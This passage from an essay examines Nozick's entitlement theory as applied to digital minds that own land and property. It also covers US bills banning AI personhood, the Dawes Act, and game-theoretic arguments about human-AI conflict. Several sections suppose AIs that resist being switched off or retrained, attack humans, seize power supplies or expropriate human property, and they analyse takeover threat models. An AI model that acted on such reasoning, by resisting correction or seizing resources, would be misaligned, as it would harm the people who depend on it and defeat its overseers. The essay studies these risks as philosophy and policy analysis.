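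Under Spafford's own proviso, a claim must leave nobody worse off than if the claimant had never existed, assuming that everybody respects the claim. It must also pass this test whichever rights the owner might later waive. An owner could always keep only the rights that harm other people most, so practically no claim to land succeeds. This would stop digital minds from buying land, but only because humans, including the bookkeeper and her father, would never have owned any land to sell.

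Spafford thinks people can still own themselves. If a person had never existed, nobody could have used their kidneys, so by Spafford's test that person's claim to the kidneys leaves nobody else worse off. A digital mind might not own its hardware by the same test, because the computer it runs on could have existed without it, and somebody else could have used that computer.

Cohen objects that Nozick considers too few alternatives. Suppose A and B each gather 10 bushels of wheat a year from common land. A then takes the land, organises the work, pays B 12 bushels and keeps 18. B is better off than before, so Nozick's proviso allows it. But if B had taken the land first and organised the work equally well, B could have had the 18 and A the 12. If B were the better organiser, both might have had more than they do now. Cohen asks why B should accept a rule of first come, first served.

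Cohen also considers joint ownership, under which A may not take the land without B's consent. B could then refuse until A offered, say, 15 bushels. Nozick assumes without argument that the land started out unowned, and Cohen thinks this needs defending. Nozick would presumably reply that believers in collective ownership also have to explain how a group came to own its territory. Cohen recognises another drawback of joint ownership. People can do almost nothing without using some part of the world, so if everyone needs everyone else's permission to use it, nobody is really in charge of their own life.

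If we allow every reasonable alternative as a baseline, somebody will always have done better under one of them. Cohen concludes that no economic system, including socialism, would satisfy a suitably strong proviso. Humans would therefore have no special complaint against digital landowners under such a proviso.

### Three people

In this hypothetical example, three people live in an economy where digital minds own most of the land. The figures are invented and in today's prices.

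- An investor spends $200,000 a year, up from $50,000, while the human share of wealth has fallen to 1 per cent.
- A retired driver can't afford rent or electricity. He lives in a charity's hostel, which gives him food and shelter worth $12,000 a year.
- The bookkeeper has no wage, no holdings and no charity.

Suppose that each of them could have had a living worth $2,000 a year in a world without property. The one holding in the table is the bookkeeper's old field, which the investor would like to walk across and the other two could use to grow food.

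| Baseline | Investor | Retired driver | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has ever owned anything | Nothing | Nothing while the charity lasts | $2,000 a year |
| This one field is unowned | $10 a year | $500 a year | $1,500 a year |
| The claimant never existed (Spafford) | Access, as nobody owns the field | Access | Access |
| Everyone owns the land jointly | Whatever he can bargain for | Whatever he can bargain for | Whatever she can bargain for |

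On Milburn's reading, the investor has no claim, however small the human share becomes. The driver has no claim either, since his $12,000 is well above $2,000. It doesn't matter that the money comes from a charity rather than the landowners. If the charity closes, the driver is in the same position as the bookkeeper. If the test is applied to the field alone, the driver does have a claim, because he would have the hostel whether or not anyone owned the field, and if nobody owned it he could also have grown vegetables there.

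Whether the driver is worse off may depend on more than money. Blincoe, in *Forcing Nozick Beyond the Minimal State*, argues that Nozick and other libertarians give too much weight to material welfare and too little to things like self-mastery. The driver eats better than he would in a world without property, but he depends on somebody else's discretion to do so. If independence counts for enough, he could still be below the baseline.

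The bookkeeper seems to have a claim. Nobody will pay for her labour because digital labour is cheaper, but she can dig and gather as well as most people, so she could support herself if she had free land. Cohen imagines Nozick saying that propertyless people whose labour isn't worth buying may die, but that they would have died in the state of nature anyway. That could be true of someone who is too ill to feed herself.

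A harder problem is how many people to assume in the world without property. Unfarmed common land could not feed billions, so if we keep today's population, the baseline is mass starvation and the bookkeeper is owed nothing. But a world without property would never have had billions of people, and she probably wouldn't have been born in it. Milburn suggests comparing an actual person with someone sufficiently similar in that world. The bookkeeper's counterpart would live among far fewer people and could presumably find food. If so, the $2,000 is a reasonable guess, but Nozick doesn't say which comparison to make.

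It also matters whether we look at her whole life or only at what happens from now on. She had decades of comfort, partly thanks to private property, and if those years count, she could be owed nothing while she starves. The castaway case suggests that they don't count. Even if he had been rich for fifty years before his ship sank, the island's owner may not send him back into the sea.

### A duty to prevent destitution?

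Nye (2020), in *Technological Displacement and the Duty to Increase Living Standards*, argues that even Nozick's followers must accept a duty to help workers who lose out to automation. In Nye's example, five people swim from a wreck towards an island. Bill gets there first, claims all of it, and lets the others ashore only if they become his slaves or give up their organs. Surely getting there first doesn't entitle him to impose those terms.

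Nye draws a "Sufficiency Proviso" from this case. Owners whose resources trace back to a claim that didn't leave others enough must give those others the means to escape destitution, if they can do so fairly easily. Nye applies the proviso to high earners who have gained from AI, and it would also apply to rich digital landowners. If it takes $15,000 a year to escape destitution, the bookkeeper would get $15,000 instead of $2,000.

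Nozick's theory supports part of this. Once the landless have no wages, it does seem to give them a claim. But Bill's victims would have had the use of the island if nobody had owned it, so Nozick's proviso already protects them. It doesn't follow that owners must lift people above what they would have had without property, and people in that world might well be destitute. Nye's larger payment needs a stronger proviso than Nozick's. (Nye also appeals to past injustices, such as land that earlier generations lost by force, but the scenario here leaves out such debts.)

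### Why compensation never becomes a share

Compensation under Nozick's proviso brings people up to a level of well-being that doesn't rise when other people get richer. Suppose the economy produces 100 units a year and supporting every destitute human at that level costs 1 unit, or 1 per cent of output. If output rises to 10,000 units and the cost stays the same, the payments fall to 0.01 per cent of output. If more expensive land raises the cost to 5 units, the payments are still only 0.05 per cent.

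The owners don't have to give back any land, either. A gatherer might need several square kilometres to feed herself, but the owners owe someone without land only a life as good as the gatherer's, and they may provide it as cheaply as they can. A small room and food from an indoor farm might be enough. Milburn reaches a similarly modest conclusion about people in Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state that may disappear under rising seas. An islander who had already shared in the benefits of private property would probably be owed only transport to somewhere like Australia, access to ordinary economic life there and perhaps a little money.

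The proviso concerns how owners' actions affect others, not how property ends up distributed, and Nozick says explicitly that it is not an "end-state principle". Digital minds could therefore own 99.99 per cent of everything, pay each destitute human the equivalent of $2,000 a year and owe nothing more. To guarantee humans a share, the theory would need a further principle, such as an equal claim to natural resources.

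### Who would have to pay?

It is obvious who must share the water in the desert, but less obvious who must help the bookkeeper, because her situation has no single cause. A million digital minds may have bought land, human landlords may have raised rents, and every landowner keeps her off some land where she could have grown food.

Milburn answers with an example of two owners, Smith and Jones, whose holdings together push Adams below the baseline, though neither would do so alone. £10,000 would compensate Adams. The fairest solution is for Smith and Jones to pay £5,000 each, but both holdings also become just if Smith or a stranger pays the full amount. If nobody pays, both are unjust. Split among a million equally responsible owners, the bookkeeper's $2,000 a year comes to a fifth of a cent each.

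Milburn thinks all the owners would have good reason to make sure somebody pays, since otherwise they all lose their just titles. But each would prefer that somebody else pay. A voluntary fund might therefore collect too little, even though the sums are trivial, and someone would need the power to make the owners pay.

Nozick's account suggests that a court wouldn't be expropriating an owner by ordering payment. He says the proviso doesn't override property rights in an emergency; rather, an owner whose holding violates the proviso never had the right to use the holding in that way. Blincoe goes further and argues that Nozick must either accept taxes that guarantee people a compensatory level of welfare, which takes him far beyond a minimal state, or admit that his theory can't satisfy its own proviso. In reply, the libertarian philosopher Jan Narveson disputes how Blincoe sets the welfare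 benchmark and what obligations follow from it. Blincoe answers that liberty has value only if people have the resources to use it.

Blincoe seems right that someone would have to collect the money if markets left people below the baseline. But a charge on those who keep others off land would be much narrower than an ordinary income tax. A digital mind that rents a computer in orbit and earns its living writing software might owe nothing, while a human with a large estate would have to pay.

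### Can digital minds invoke the proviso?

If digital minds have the same rights as humans, the proviso against leaving others worse off should protect them too. Milburn makes this argument about animals. He thinks even Nozick's low baseline is demanding, because wild animals get almost none of the benefits of private property. If a company buys a wood and fells it, the animals there may end up worse off than in a world without property, and the company can't compensate them with money. It would have to improve another part of the wood or move them somewhere suitable.

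A digital mind is harder to compare with anything in a world without property. Milburn contrasts Helen, a border collie, with Ellie, a hen bred to lay ten times as many eggs as her nearest natural counterpart. A world without property would have no border collies, but it would have wolves and dingoes, which he considers similar enough to compare with Helen. It would have nothing similar enough to compare with Ellie, so the proviso can't protect her, though she keeps whatever basic rights she has. A digital mind designed from scratch seems to be in Ellie's position, since nothing like it could exist without data centres. An upload might be in Helen's position, because we could compare it with a person who has a similar mind and a biological body.

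The result changes if we test one holding at a time. A digital mind with no place to operate could argue that it would be better off if a certain stretch of sunny desert were unowned, because it could put solar panels there. It could also make Cohen's complaint, since humans claimed the land long before any digital mind existed. If humans kept every fixed resource to protect themselves, as in one of Korinek's conditions for their survival, they might owe compensation to the digital minds they shut out.

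If each copy counted as a separate person, a destitute digital mind that made a million copies of itself would turn one such claim into a million, making the claims very expensive to meet. The landowners could fairly reply that whoever made the copies is responsible for supporting them, as parents are for feeding a child.

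## Would letting digital minds own property make human property safer?

A landowner will pay the bookkeeper her $2,000 a year only if somebody can make him. Every title in the scenario also depends on enforcement, and so far the scenario has assumed that courts and police protect humans and digital minds alike. That assumption needs support once digital minds do most of the work and could perhaps win a fight against humans. One suggestion is that owning property would give digital minds a reason to maintain this protection, because they too would have something to lose if property stopped being safe.

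If that is right, human title would be respected, but humans might still hold little property under it. Secure title would matter to the man with the $4.5 billion plot, who wants to know whether anyone will take it from him, but the bookkeeper has no property left to protect.

### US law on AI ownership

AI systems can't own anything under current US law. Ownership requires legal personhood, which is the ability to bear legal rights and duties. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) counts 12 states where lawmakers have introduced bills against AI personhood since 2022. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have enacted theirs.

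Idaho's 2022 law was the first in the country to deny legal personhood to AI, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*, and it also denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood for AI, which it lists alongside plants, land and the weather. The definition of legal personhood in AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* covers the rights of persons "other than an individual", so the law seems to rule out even the kind of personhood that a company has. Tennessee followed in April 2026 with a law that, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, clarifies that "person" in the state's code does not include AI, software or any type of machine.

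Ohio's bill would prohibit AI systems from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability, according to *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (Strohacker, 2025). *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) listed the bill as pending in June and reported that Oklahoma's House had passed a similar one by 94 votes to 2. In September, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reported plans for a bill in Kentucky.

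These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no rights to lose. AI Frontiers explains that their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AI personhood in the future. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* reports almost no organised opposition. But not every government is moving in this direction. Brakel (2026), in *Should AIs be people too?*, reports that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June.

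### What a ban would do to the scenario

If digital minds couldn't own anything, the money they earned would go to whoever owned them. In the 99-to-1 example, the 1 unit growing at 10 per cent a year could belong to a few thousand human shareholders in AI companies, while everyone else starts with 99 units growing at 4 per cent. With continuous growth rates, as before, the shareholders would own 99 per cent of everything after about 153 years, and all other humans would own 1 per cent.

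Humans keep 100 per cent of property in this version, but the bookkeeper is no better off. Software still takes her clients, and her rent still rises if an AI company wants the land. Unlike digital minds, rich humans need food and housing, so they would want some farms to stay farms, but a few thousand families don't need many.

A ban on digital minds owning property therefore protects humans' total share of property without protecting most individual people. It also leaves AI systems with no legal property to lose if they ever became able to take things by force.

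### Does the entitlement theory permit a ban?

A ban on ownership takes nothing from AI systems if they have no rights, but the entitlement theory can hardly allow one if they are digital minds with the same rights as humans. Nozick compares taxing earnings to forced labour, and a ban hands all of a digital mind's earnings to somebody else. It also stops humans from selling or giving their property to digital minds. The state laws apply whatever the facts about AI systems turn out to be. The Regulatory Review objects that the laws close the question permanently, even though Anthropic calls the moral status of its own model "deeply uncertain".

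Nozick's chapter on risk might offer a way round this. He lets people prohibit an activity that could endanger them, provided they compensate those whom the prohibition disadvantages. One of his examples is forbidding an epileptic to drive. If ownership by digital minds endangered human lives, humans could perhaps forbid it on the same terms. Digital minds would be hard to compensate if they weren't allowed to own anything, but humans might guarantee them computer time, for instance.

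Under the entitlement theory, the case for banning digital minds from owning property depends on whether a ban would make people safer. There is a serious argument that it would make them less safe.

### Peace through trade

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans should give advanced AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue for damage, because this would make violent conflict less likely. They have in mind AIs that pursue their own goals, plan strategically and are roughly as powerful as humans. Their argument does not depend on whether these AIs are conscious.

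Under current law, a company that owns an AI with unwanted goals has every reason to switch it off or retrain it. The AI has reason to prevent this, and to disable the police and governments that would take the company's side. Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AIs as two players. Each can attack, which means trying to disable the other permanently, or ignore the other and get on with its own projects. Each player's payoffs are as follows:

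| | The other side attacks | The other side ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignore | 0 | 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does. If the other side attacks, attacking yields 1,000 instead of 0, and if it doesn't, attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000. Humans and AIs therefore both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if they had left each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish AIs doesn't help, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

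A right not to be deleted would prevent conflict only under some payoffs. Suppose humans still make AIs work for them but must treat them better. With the payoffs above, this can succeed. If obedient AIs get 1,500, they do better than by fighting back, and humans get 3,500, which is more than they would get by ignoring the AIs. But if a one-sided attack yields only 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must give the AIs more than 1,000 of it to stop them fighting. That leaves humans less than 2,999, so they would do better to ignore the AIs, and the AIs' best response to being ignored is to attack. AIs would also have reason to doubt that humans would go on honouring a right that reduced human payoffs so much.

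Contracts work differently because both sides gain from them. Humans and AIs can't enforce an agreement not to fight, because no court could punish the winner of a war. But they can enforce a contract to exchange a vaccine design for computer time. In the model, each trade earns each side 3. A successful attack earns 5,000 but ends the game. Trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001.

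AIs need property rights as well as contract rights, or somebody could confiscate whatever they earned. If humans could destroy an AI without paying damages, their offers to it would be closer to threats.

Trade doesn't make peace certain. Both sides do best if both trade, but if either expects the other to attack, it does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant these rights while AIs are still weak. Humans could make weak AIs work for nothing, so paying them would show that humans meant to cooperate.

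The model leaves out discounting, the tendency to value later gains less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally only increase the number of trades needed, but that seems too optimistic. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 points (3/0.001), so a 5,000-point attack is always worth more. Trading is worth more than attacking only if the value of each trade is less than 0.06 per cent below that of the one before. A thousand trades a day would easily meet this condition, but one trade a month would require a discount rate well under 1 per cent a year. The payoffs are only illustrative, but in general trade has to be worth a lot compared with what an attacker could seize.

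Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. This supports the idea that trade discourages violence between people who can go on producing things for each other, but it is less relevant to a group with nothing left to sell.

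### When humans run out of things to sell

Salib and Goldstein expect AIs to want human resources such as land even if they don't want human labour. War would destroy some of those resources, so AIs have a reason to buy instead of fight, "but only until the resources were reallocated." This is a serious limitation if digital minds buy most human property, because each purchase of land, though peaceful, weakens their reason to stay peaceful. Someone who has sold all her land has nothing else the buyer might want to trade for.

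In the long run, then, the argument depends on human labour remaining worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. In one of their examples, an AI that wants only to discover prime numbers hires humans to look after its servers so that it can use its scarce computer chips to find primes. It can pay them in energy or vaccine formulas, which it can easily provide. But if the AI is short of energy, it gains nothing by hiring humans, who need energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have strong reason to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

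In Korinek's model, wages depended on much the same condition, whether humans and digital minds want the same scarce resource. If they do, digital minds would have the most reason to take human property by force just when many humans were already struggling to pay for food and rent.

The destruction that war causes could still protect humans. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20 per cent of all resources and that either side is equally likely to win. Each side can expect 40 per cent of the original resources, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each of them more than that. If digital minds owned 99 per cent of everything and were certain to win, the same war would leave them with 80 per cent of the original resources, so they would lose by starting it. They would gain only if the war destroyed less than 1 per cent.

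A small human share is somewhat safer than a large one, because there is less to take. But digital minds with 99 per cent of all wealth could probably afford weapons that destroyed very little besides their targets. Salib and Goldstein suggest that humans could keep some means of crippling advanced chip production in an emergency. Losing that production would hurt AIs much more than people.

### What Salib and Goldstein allow AIs to accumulate

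Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal would let AIs amass wealth. Their main worry is that an AI might use its wealth to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from humans and nothing to gain by trading with them. They would therefore attach duties to the rights. For instance, AIs might have to report how they use computing power, and the law could forbid them to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve themselves without human oversight. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to make certain deals. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely.

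The entitlement theory could accept some of these duties as protection against force, but it would have trouble justifying others. One suggestion is to forbid AIs from improving at tasks that humans still do more efficiently. This would protect human workers from competition, but Nozick doesn't think people are wronged when they lose customers to a better competitor.

Salib and Goldstein also discuss whether a human government might tax away all the property of AIs that can't vote. They point out that few governments do this to foreign companies or to immigrants who can't vote, because extortionate taxes would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. Governments could still impose moderate taxes, which Nozick rejects.

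The game does not guarantee humans any particular share. The model gives each side 3 from every trade, but suppose that AIs got 5.9 and humans got 0.1. After 50,001 trades, humans would have about 5,000 and AIs about 295,000. Both would have done at least as well as they would have from a successful attack, but humans would own less than 2 per cent of the total.

### Fear of being next

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi thinks humans could keep their property even if AIs never want to buy anything from them. Assadi asks why the other 49 US states don't seize Alaska, whose property is worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that a seizure would make everyone else wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. If AIs owned property, they would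 have the same reason not to rob humans, including humans who did no work and lived off rents and dividends.

Assadi's historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' policy of seizing factories and grain after the Russian Revolution. In the AXRP interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, he tells Daniel Filan that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, the grain harvest by 40 per cent and the population of Moscow and Petrograd by almost 60 per cent. A civil war was going on at the same time, so the policy can't explain all of the decline. The Bolsheviks also took property from people who were producing things, and taking it from idle owners might do less damage.

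The strength of Assadi's argument depends on how much there is to steal. Suppose digital minds own 99 per cent of all property and divide the remaining 1 per cent among themselves in proportion to wealth. Each becomes about 1 per cent richer. If the theft adds more than about 1 percentage point to a digital mind's risk of later losing everything, it is a bad bargain. If humans owned half of all property, the thieves would double their wealth, and only an added risk of more than 50 percentage points would put them off. (This assumes that they care only about their average expected wealth.)

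On this argument, as in the example of the war, humans' property becomes safer as their share of all property shrinks. Humans may well keep what they have partly because it has become too little to be worth the trouble of taking.

Assadi sees three other rules that AIs might adopt in place of general property rights. One is that a single superintelligent AI owns everything. Such an AI would have nobody to fear and no reason to respect human property rights. This could happen if AI improved itself so fast that one system far surpassed all others. In January 2026, Assadi put the chance of this at only 5 to 10 per cent. Anyone who thinks it much more likely should have less confidence in the argument.

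AIs might also become so good at acting together that they could rob everyone else without fearing one another. Assadi replies that Amazon is far better organised than a man who sells ice cream on the beach, yet doesn't take his stock. AIs would still find it hard to bind their future selves to an agreement or to prove that they were telling the truth. This seems right but incomplete, because Amazon and the ice-cream seller are also subject to the same courts, which Amazon couldn't overpower.

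The third alternative is that AIs respect property rights only among themselves. Assadi thinks a ban on AI ownership makes this more likely, because it divides humans from AIs and gives every AI the same grievance. The division is less obvious if some AIs own land and companies alongside humans and trade with them. This is probably the best reason to think letting digital minds own property would make human property safer.

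Letting digital minds own property wouldn't slow the fall in the human share unless AIs chose to give some of their earnings back. Assadi expects companies to train them to do so, since nobody would pay to build an AI that kept its wages. Filan answers that if companies could do this reliably, they could train AIs to do whatever else humans wanted, and property rights would matter much less. Assadi thinks the first AIs might be easy to train this way but later ones could drift, and property rights would then have to protect people.

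The entitlement theory allows gifts. But a digital mind that gives away its wages because the recipient designed it to may not be giving them voluntarily, just as the bookkeeper would not be selling voluntarily if the buyer had manipulated her. Assadi also suggests that the company keep part of the AI's earnings as a kind of equity. This too would need the digital mind's consent, because Nozick denies that creators own the persons they create.

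### Where the line would fall

Filan objects that AIs could choose to respect the property only of those who do useful work. Property rights encourage production, which is a reason to respect the property of anyone who produces something, but this reason doesn't apply to humans who produce nothing. An AI that does useful work could support taking these humans' property without expecting to lose its own.

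Assadi replies that the AI won't be useful forever. Suppose the weakest AIs do simple jobs today. When newer models eventually replace them, these AIs will live on their savings, just as humans do. If they have helped establish that owners who don't work may be robbed, nothing will protect those savings.

Filan then imagines a best possible AI that makes up 60 per cent of the workforce and never has to worry about becoming obsolete. Assadi answers that the weaker AIs in the other 40 per cent would still worry, and might refuse to work for the same wages after seeing what happened to humans. Filan suggests that the strong AIs could then kill the weak ones and run copies of themselves on their computers. Assadi replies that the weak AIs could destroy those computers first, and that simple jobs would probably still require small, cheap models, which the strong AIs would have to rebuild.

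Assadi also considers whether upgrades could keep AIs from ever becoming obsolete, and asks why humans couldn't have upgrades too. Filan answers that engineers could design an AI to be easy to improve, whereas nobody designed the human brain that way.

Assadi's reply about obsolescence is plausible for AIs that save, expect better models to replace them and care what happens to their savings afterwards. It doesn't cover an AI that spends everything it earns, or one that would willingly leave its property to its successor. And fear of being next protects property only if owners see the danger in time. Assadi alludes to the German pastor Martin Niemöller, who at first supported Hitler and turned against the Nazis only when they came for members of his own congregation, too late to help the earlier victims.

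In the 1830s, Andrew Jackson's government drove the Cherokees from land that treaties had guaranteed them. Assadi argues that this harmed even the United States, because other tribes stopped trusting its promises and the wars against them got worse. But white settlers don't seem to have concluded that their own farms were at risk. The law protected their property and not the Cherokees', and it was stable enough that they kept investing. Digital minds might likewise see no connection between taking human land and the safety of their own.

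Assadi draws a narrower lesson from history, which is that total expropriation is most likely if a powerful, clearly separate society of AIs suddenly encounters human society. The Cherokee case is less relevant if different AIs develop slowly inside companies that also employ humans and are owned by them.

### Losing title without a seizure

Jan Kulveit and the AI safety researcher Simon Lermen doubt that property rights would survive. Property rights protect owners only as far as courts and police enforce them. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states serve people well mainly while they depend on those people. If so, a state that got nearly all its revenue from digital minds would have less reason to protect human property. The criticism of economic models in *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* also applies to anyone who assumes that today's property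 law will last for centuries.

A change in property law could force people to sell their land without looking like theft. Suppose the government taxes all land at 5 per cent of its value each year, whoever owns it. Digital minds that earn 10 per cent on their land can pay. The man with the $4.5 billion plot owes $225 million a year and earns nothing from it, so he must sell unless he has enough money elsewhere. A digital mind with a profitable use for its land needn't fear being forced to sell too, because it can afford the tax.

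Nozick would say this tax violates the man's rights, but Assadi's argument is about what digital minds would find prudent, and this tax would give them little to fear. The argument seems stronger against a sudden seizure of all human property than against a long series of general laws that each suit owners who use their land productively.

Human property could also lose its value while humans keep legal title to it. A court might uphold a family's ownership of a farm even though every road and power line around it served somebody else. This is less likely if many humans still have money to spend, so the security of human property depends partly on how much humans own.

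### Corporations that AIs run and humans own

AI Frontiers notes that the bans on AI personhood don't address whether a non-person may run a corporation. *How to Count AIs* proposes a version of this, in which AIs run corporations and humans own them. Such a corporation would be a legal person, so like any other company it could hold property, make contracts and pay damages.

In the scenario, having AIs run corporations owned by humans would give the AIs something to manage and protect without reducing the human share. If such a corporation buys the bookkeeper's field, the field still belongs to the corporation's human shareholders. This arrangement might also preserve some of the benefits of trade that Salib and Goldstein describe, because an AI could make a reliable deal through its corporation. But the AI would have less to lose than an owner would, since it has only its job at stake if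 the shareholders may dismiss it and keep everything.

Legal title would be worth having only if the shareholders could use it. A person who owns shares in 50 corporations, each of which signs 10,000 contracts a day, can't check what the managers are doing. If the managers never pay a dividend and nobody can replace them, the shares are property in little more than name. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026), who think AI personhood would be disastrous, recommend keeping natural persons in control and creating a system of registration.

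AI-run companies could also make other people's property less safe. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank warns that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business into many entities that each hold very little capital (Legal Theory Blog, *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, 2026). If a firm split itself into 1,000 companies with $1,000 each, and one of them did $1 million of damage by polluting a neighbour's farm, the neighbour would collect only $1,000 even if a court upheld her claim in full. Many of these entities may also run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

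If AIs are digital minds with rights, the entitlement theory lets them run companies for human owners as long as they agree to the terms. Some would probably accept, as human managers do. The theory doesn't allow a law that denies them alternatives such as working for themselves or buying shares. Once they may buy shares, humans own these companies only until the shareholders decide to sell.

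## Would limits on selling keep property in human hands?

Lawyers call property "inalienable" if its owner has no power to sell it or give it away. Digital minds couldn't buy an inalienable farm or company share, however rich they became. Making human property inalienable could keep particular things, such as farmland, in human hands. But it wouldn't guarantee that humans kept their share of all property, because digital minds could still build new wealth of their own.

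Full ownership in Nozick's sense includes the right to sell, because an owner may decide what happens to the thing owned. Essential Scholars (2023) describes his thought experiment in which people sell rights over themselves one at a time, such as the right to decide which countries they buy goods from. Whoever holds a majority of the shares in a person's rights has authority over that person. Essential Scholars disputes critics' conclusion that people could sell themselves into slavery. But Nozick writes near the end of his book that he believes a free system would allow this. He adds that it would also let people permanently bind themselves never to do it. By the same reasoning, a farmer may give up her right to sell her farm, but nobody else may take that right from her.

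### Why everyone might sell and regret it

Suppose 1,000 families own all the land in a valley, one plot each. Digital minds offer every family $20,000 more than its plot is worth to it. Each sale also costs all 1,000 families $50, including the family that sells, because humans lose some of their influence over the valley's water supply. A family's gain or loss then depends on what the others do:

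| | No other family sells | All the other families sell |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the plot | $0 | −$49,950 |
| Sell the plot | +$19,950 | −$30,000 |

Selling leaves a family $19,950 better off whatever the others do. If they all sell, each gains $20,000 from its own sale and loses $50,000 from the 1,000 sales combined. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between humans and AIs in Salib and Goldstein's model. A law against selling to digital minds would leave every family $30,000 better off than if they all sold.

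The result depends on each sale harming people whom the buyer doesn't pay. Loss of influence is a clear case, although it probably wouldn't come in equal steps of $50. If each plot carries one vote on the water board, the first plot sold to digital minds changes very little, but the 501st gives them a majority. Rising land prices are a less clear case because they enrich families who still own land. Higher prices hurt humans as a group mainly once digital minds own much of the land and collect the gains.

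### The allotment of Native American land

The United States came close to testing inalienable land, though brutally and unfairly. The General Allotment Act of 1887, known as the Dawes Act, let the president divide reservations, which tribes held in common, into private plots. According to the Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History*, the plots were usually between 40 and 160 acres. Supporters thought private ownership would make Native Americans live like white farmers, and many also wanted reservation land for settlers, railroads and mines.

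The Dawes Act gave the new owners some protection. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the family could use the land but not sell it, and the state couldn't tax it. The owner would then get a "fee patent", a title without these restrictions.

In 1902, after only fifteen years, Congress began to weaken the protection by letting heirs sell inherited plots with official approval. The Burke Act of 1906 let the secretary of the interior issue a fee patent early to any owner he judged "competent", even if the owner didn't want one. The Indian Reorganization Act of 1934 ended allotment and extended the remaining trusts indefinitely.

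By 1934, Native Americans had lost about two-thirds of the land they held in 1887. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation reports that their holdings fell from 138 million acres to 48 million. Butler and Gutmann's *Land under the jurisdiction of the Bureau of Indian Affairs* gives 136.4 million and 49.4 million, although officials didn't count the same kinds of land every year.

Individual owners sold only a minority of the land lost under allotment. About 60 million acres were "surplus" land, left over after officials had assigned the plots. The Native Lands Advocacy Project's *The General Allotment Act of 1887 Crippled Native Agriculture for Generations* divides this into 38 million acres that tribes ceded and 22 million that the government opened to homesteaders. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation attributes another 27 million acres to the later laws that loosened restrictions on individual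 plots. That is a little under a third of the total loss, and it includes a great deal of land that nobody freely sold.

*I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen, 2025) describes what happened to owners who received fee patents. Between 1906 and 1920 the government issued more than 32,000 patents covering 4.2 million acres, and it forced about 10,000 on people who hadn't agreed. A patent made the land taxable. Many owners had no cash, so they mortgaged their land to pay the tax, couldn't repay the loan, and then either sold the land or lost it. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah, who had not wanted her patent, said in 1928 that she had to sell because she had no money for taxes and owed other debts. In the earlier example, the land tax could force out the man with the $4.5 billion plot in much the same way.

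Others lost land without deciding to sell. A Citizen Potawatomi man learned in 1926 that officials had sold his plot for unpaid taxes. Nobody had told him that he had a fee patent or owed tax. Fraud was common too. At the Otoe Agency, two officials worked with a land dealer to get about two dozen people to apply for patents, vouched for their competence and charged them for the service. It's hard to divide the 27 million acres between free sales, tax seizures and fraud, because the loss of a single plot could involve all three.

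The closest thing to free sale came in 1907 and 1908, when owners applied for patents and officials approved nearly all of them. In 1908 the government found that 60 per cent of the people with patents had already lost their land. Some had probably fallen into debt or been swindled, so this isn't the rate at which well-informed owners would choose to sell, but it is very high for such a short time. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation says some people sold after their trusts ended because they couldn't support themselves and had nothing else to sell, which was also the bookkeeper's reason for selling her field.

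Butler and Gutmann's figures show that tribal land, which no individual could sell, grew from 35.4 million acres in 1939 to 39.6 million in 1970, while individual trust land fell from 17.6 million to 10.7 million. The same thing happened on particular reservations. Murray reports in *Indian Land Transactions* that individual trust land on the Blackfeet reservation shrank by 22 per cent between 1947 and 1957, while tribal land grew by almost half. The decline in individual trust land overstates what Native Americans lost, because some of the land went to the tribes and some owners may have kept their plots after the trust ended.

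Individual plots could still leave trust because the 1934 law didn't forbid fee patents. An early draft banned them, but the Interior Department's *Wheeler-Howard Act--Fee Patent* (1934) records that the ban was deliberately removed at a hearing.

### How far the comparison goes

Most of this would be unjust under the entitlement theory. Nobody in the digital minds scenario breaks up commonly owned land by force, decides who is competent to own property, or sells people's homes for taxes they never agreed to pay. We therefore can't use the two-thirds loss to predict how much land humans would sell to digital minds, and rich, well-informed owners might sell far less.

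The Dawes Act gives good reason to doubt that secure title is enough to protect people with bills to pay and little income, who may have to sell if they are free to. It also suggests that a legal ban on selling may not last once the buyers have political influence. Congress loosened the Act's restrictions when settlers wanted the land, and digital minds that could vote or lobby might get a similar law changed just as quickly. Reversing the losses is much harder. The Native Lands Advocacy Project quotes an estimate that tribes have regained only about 8 per cent of the 90 million acres they lost.

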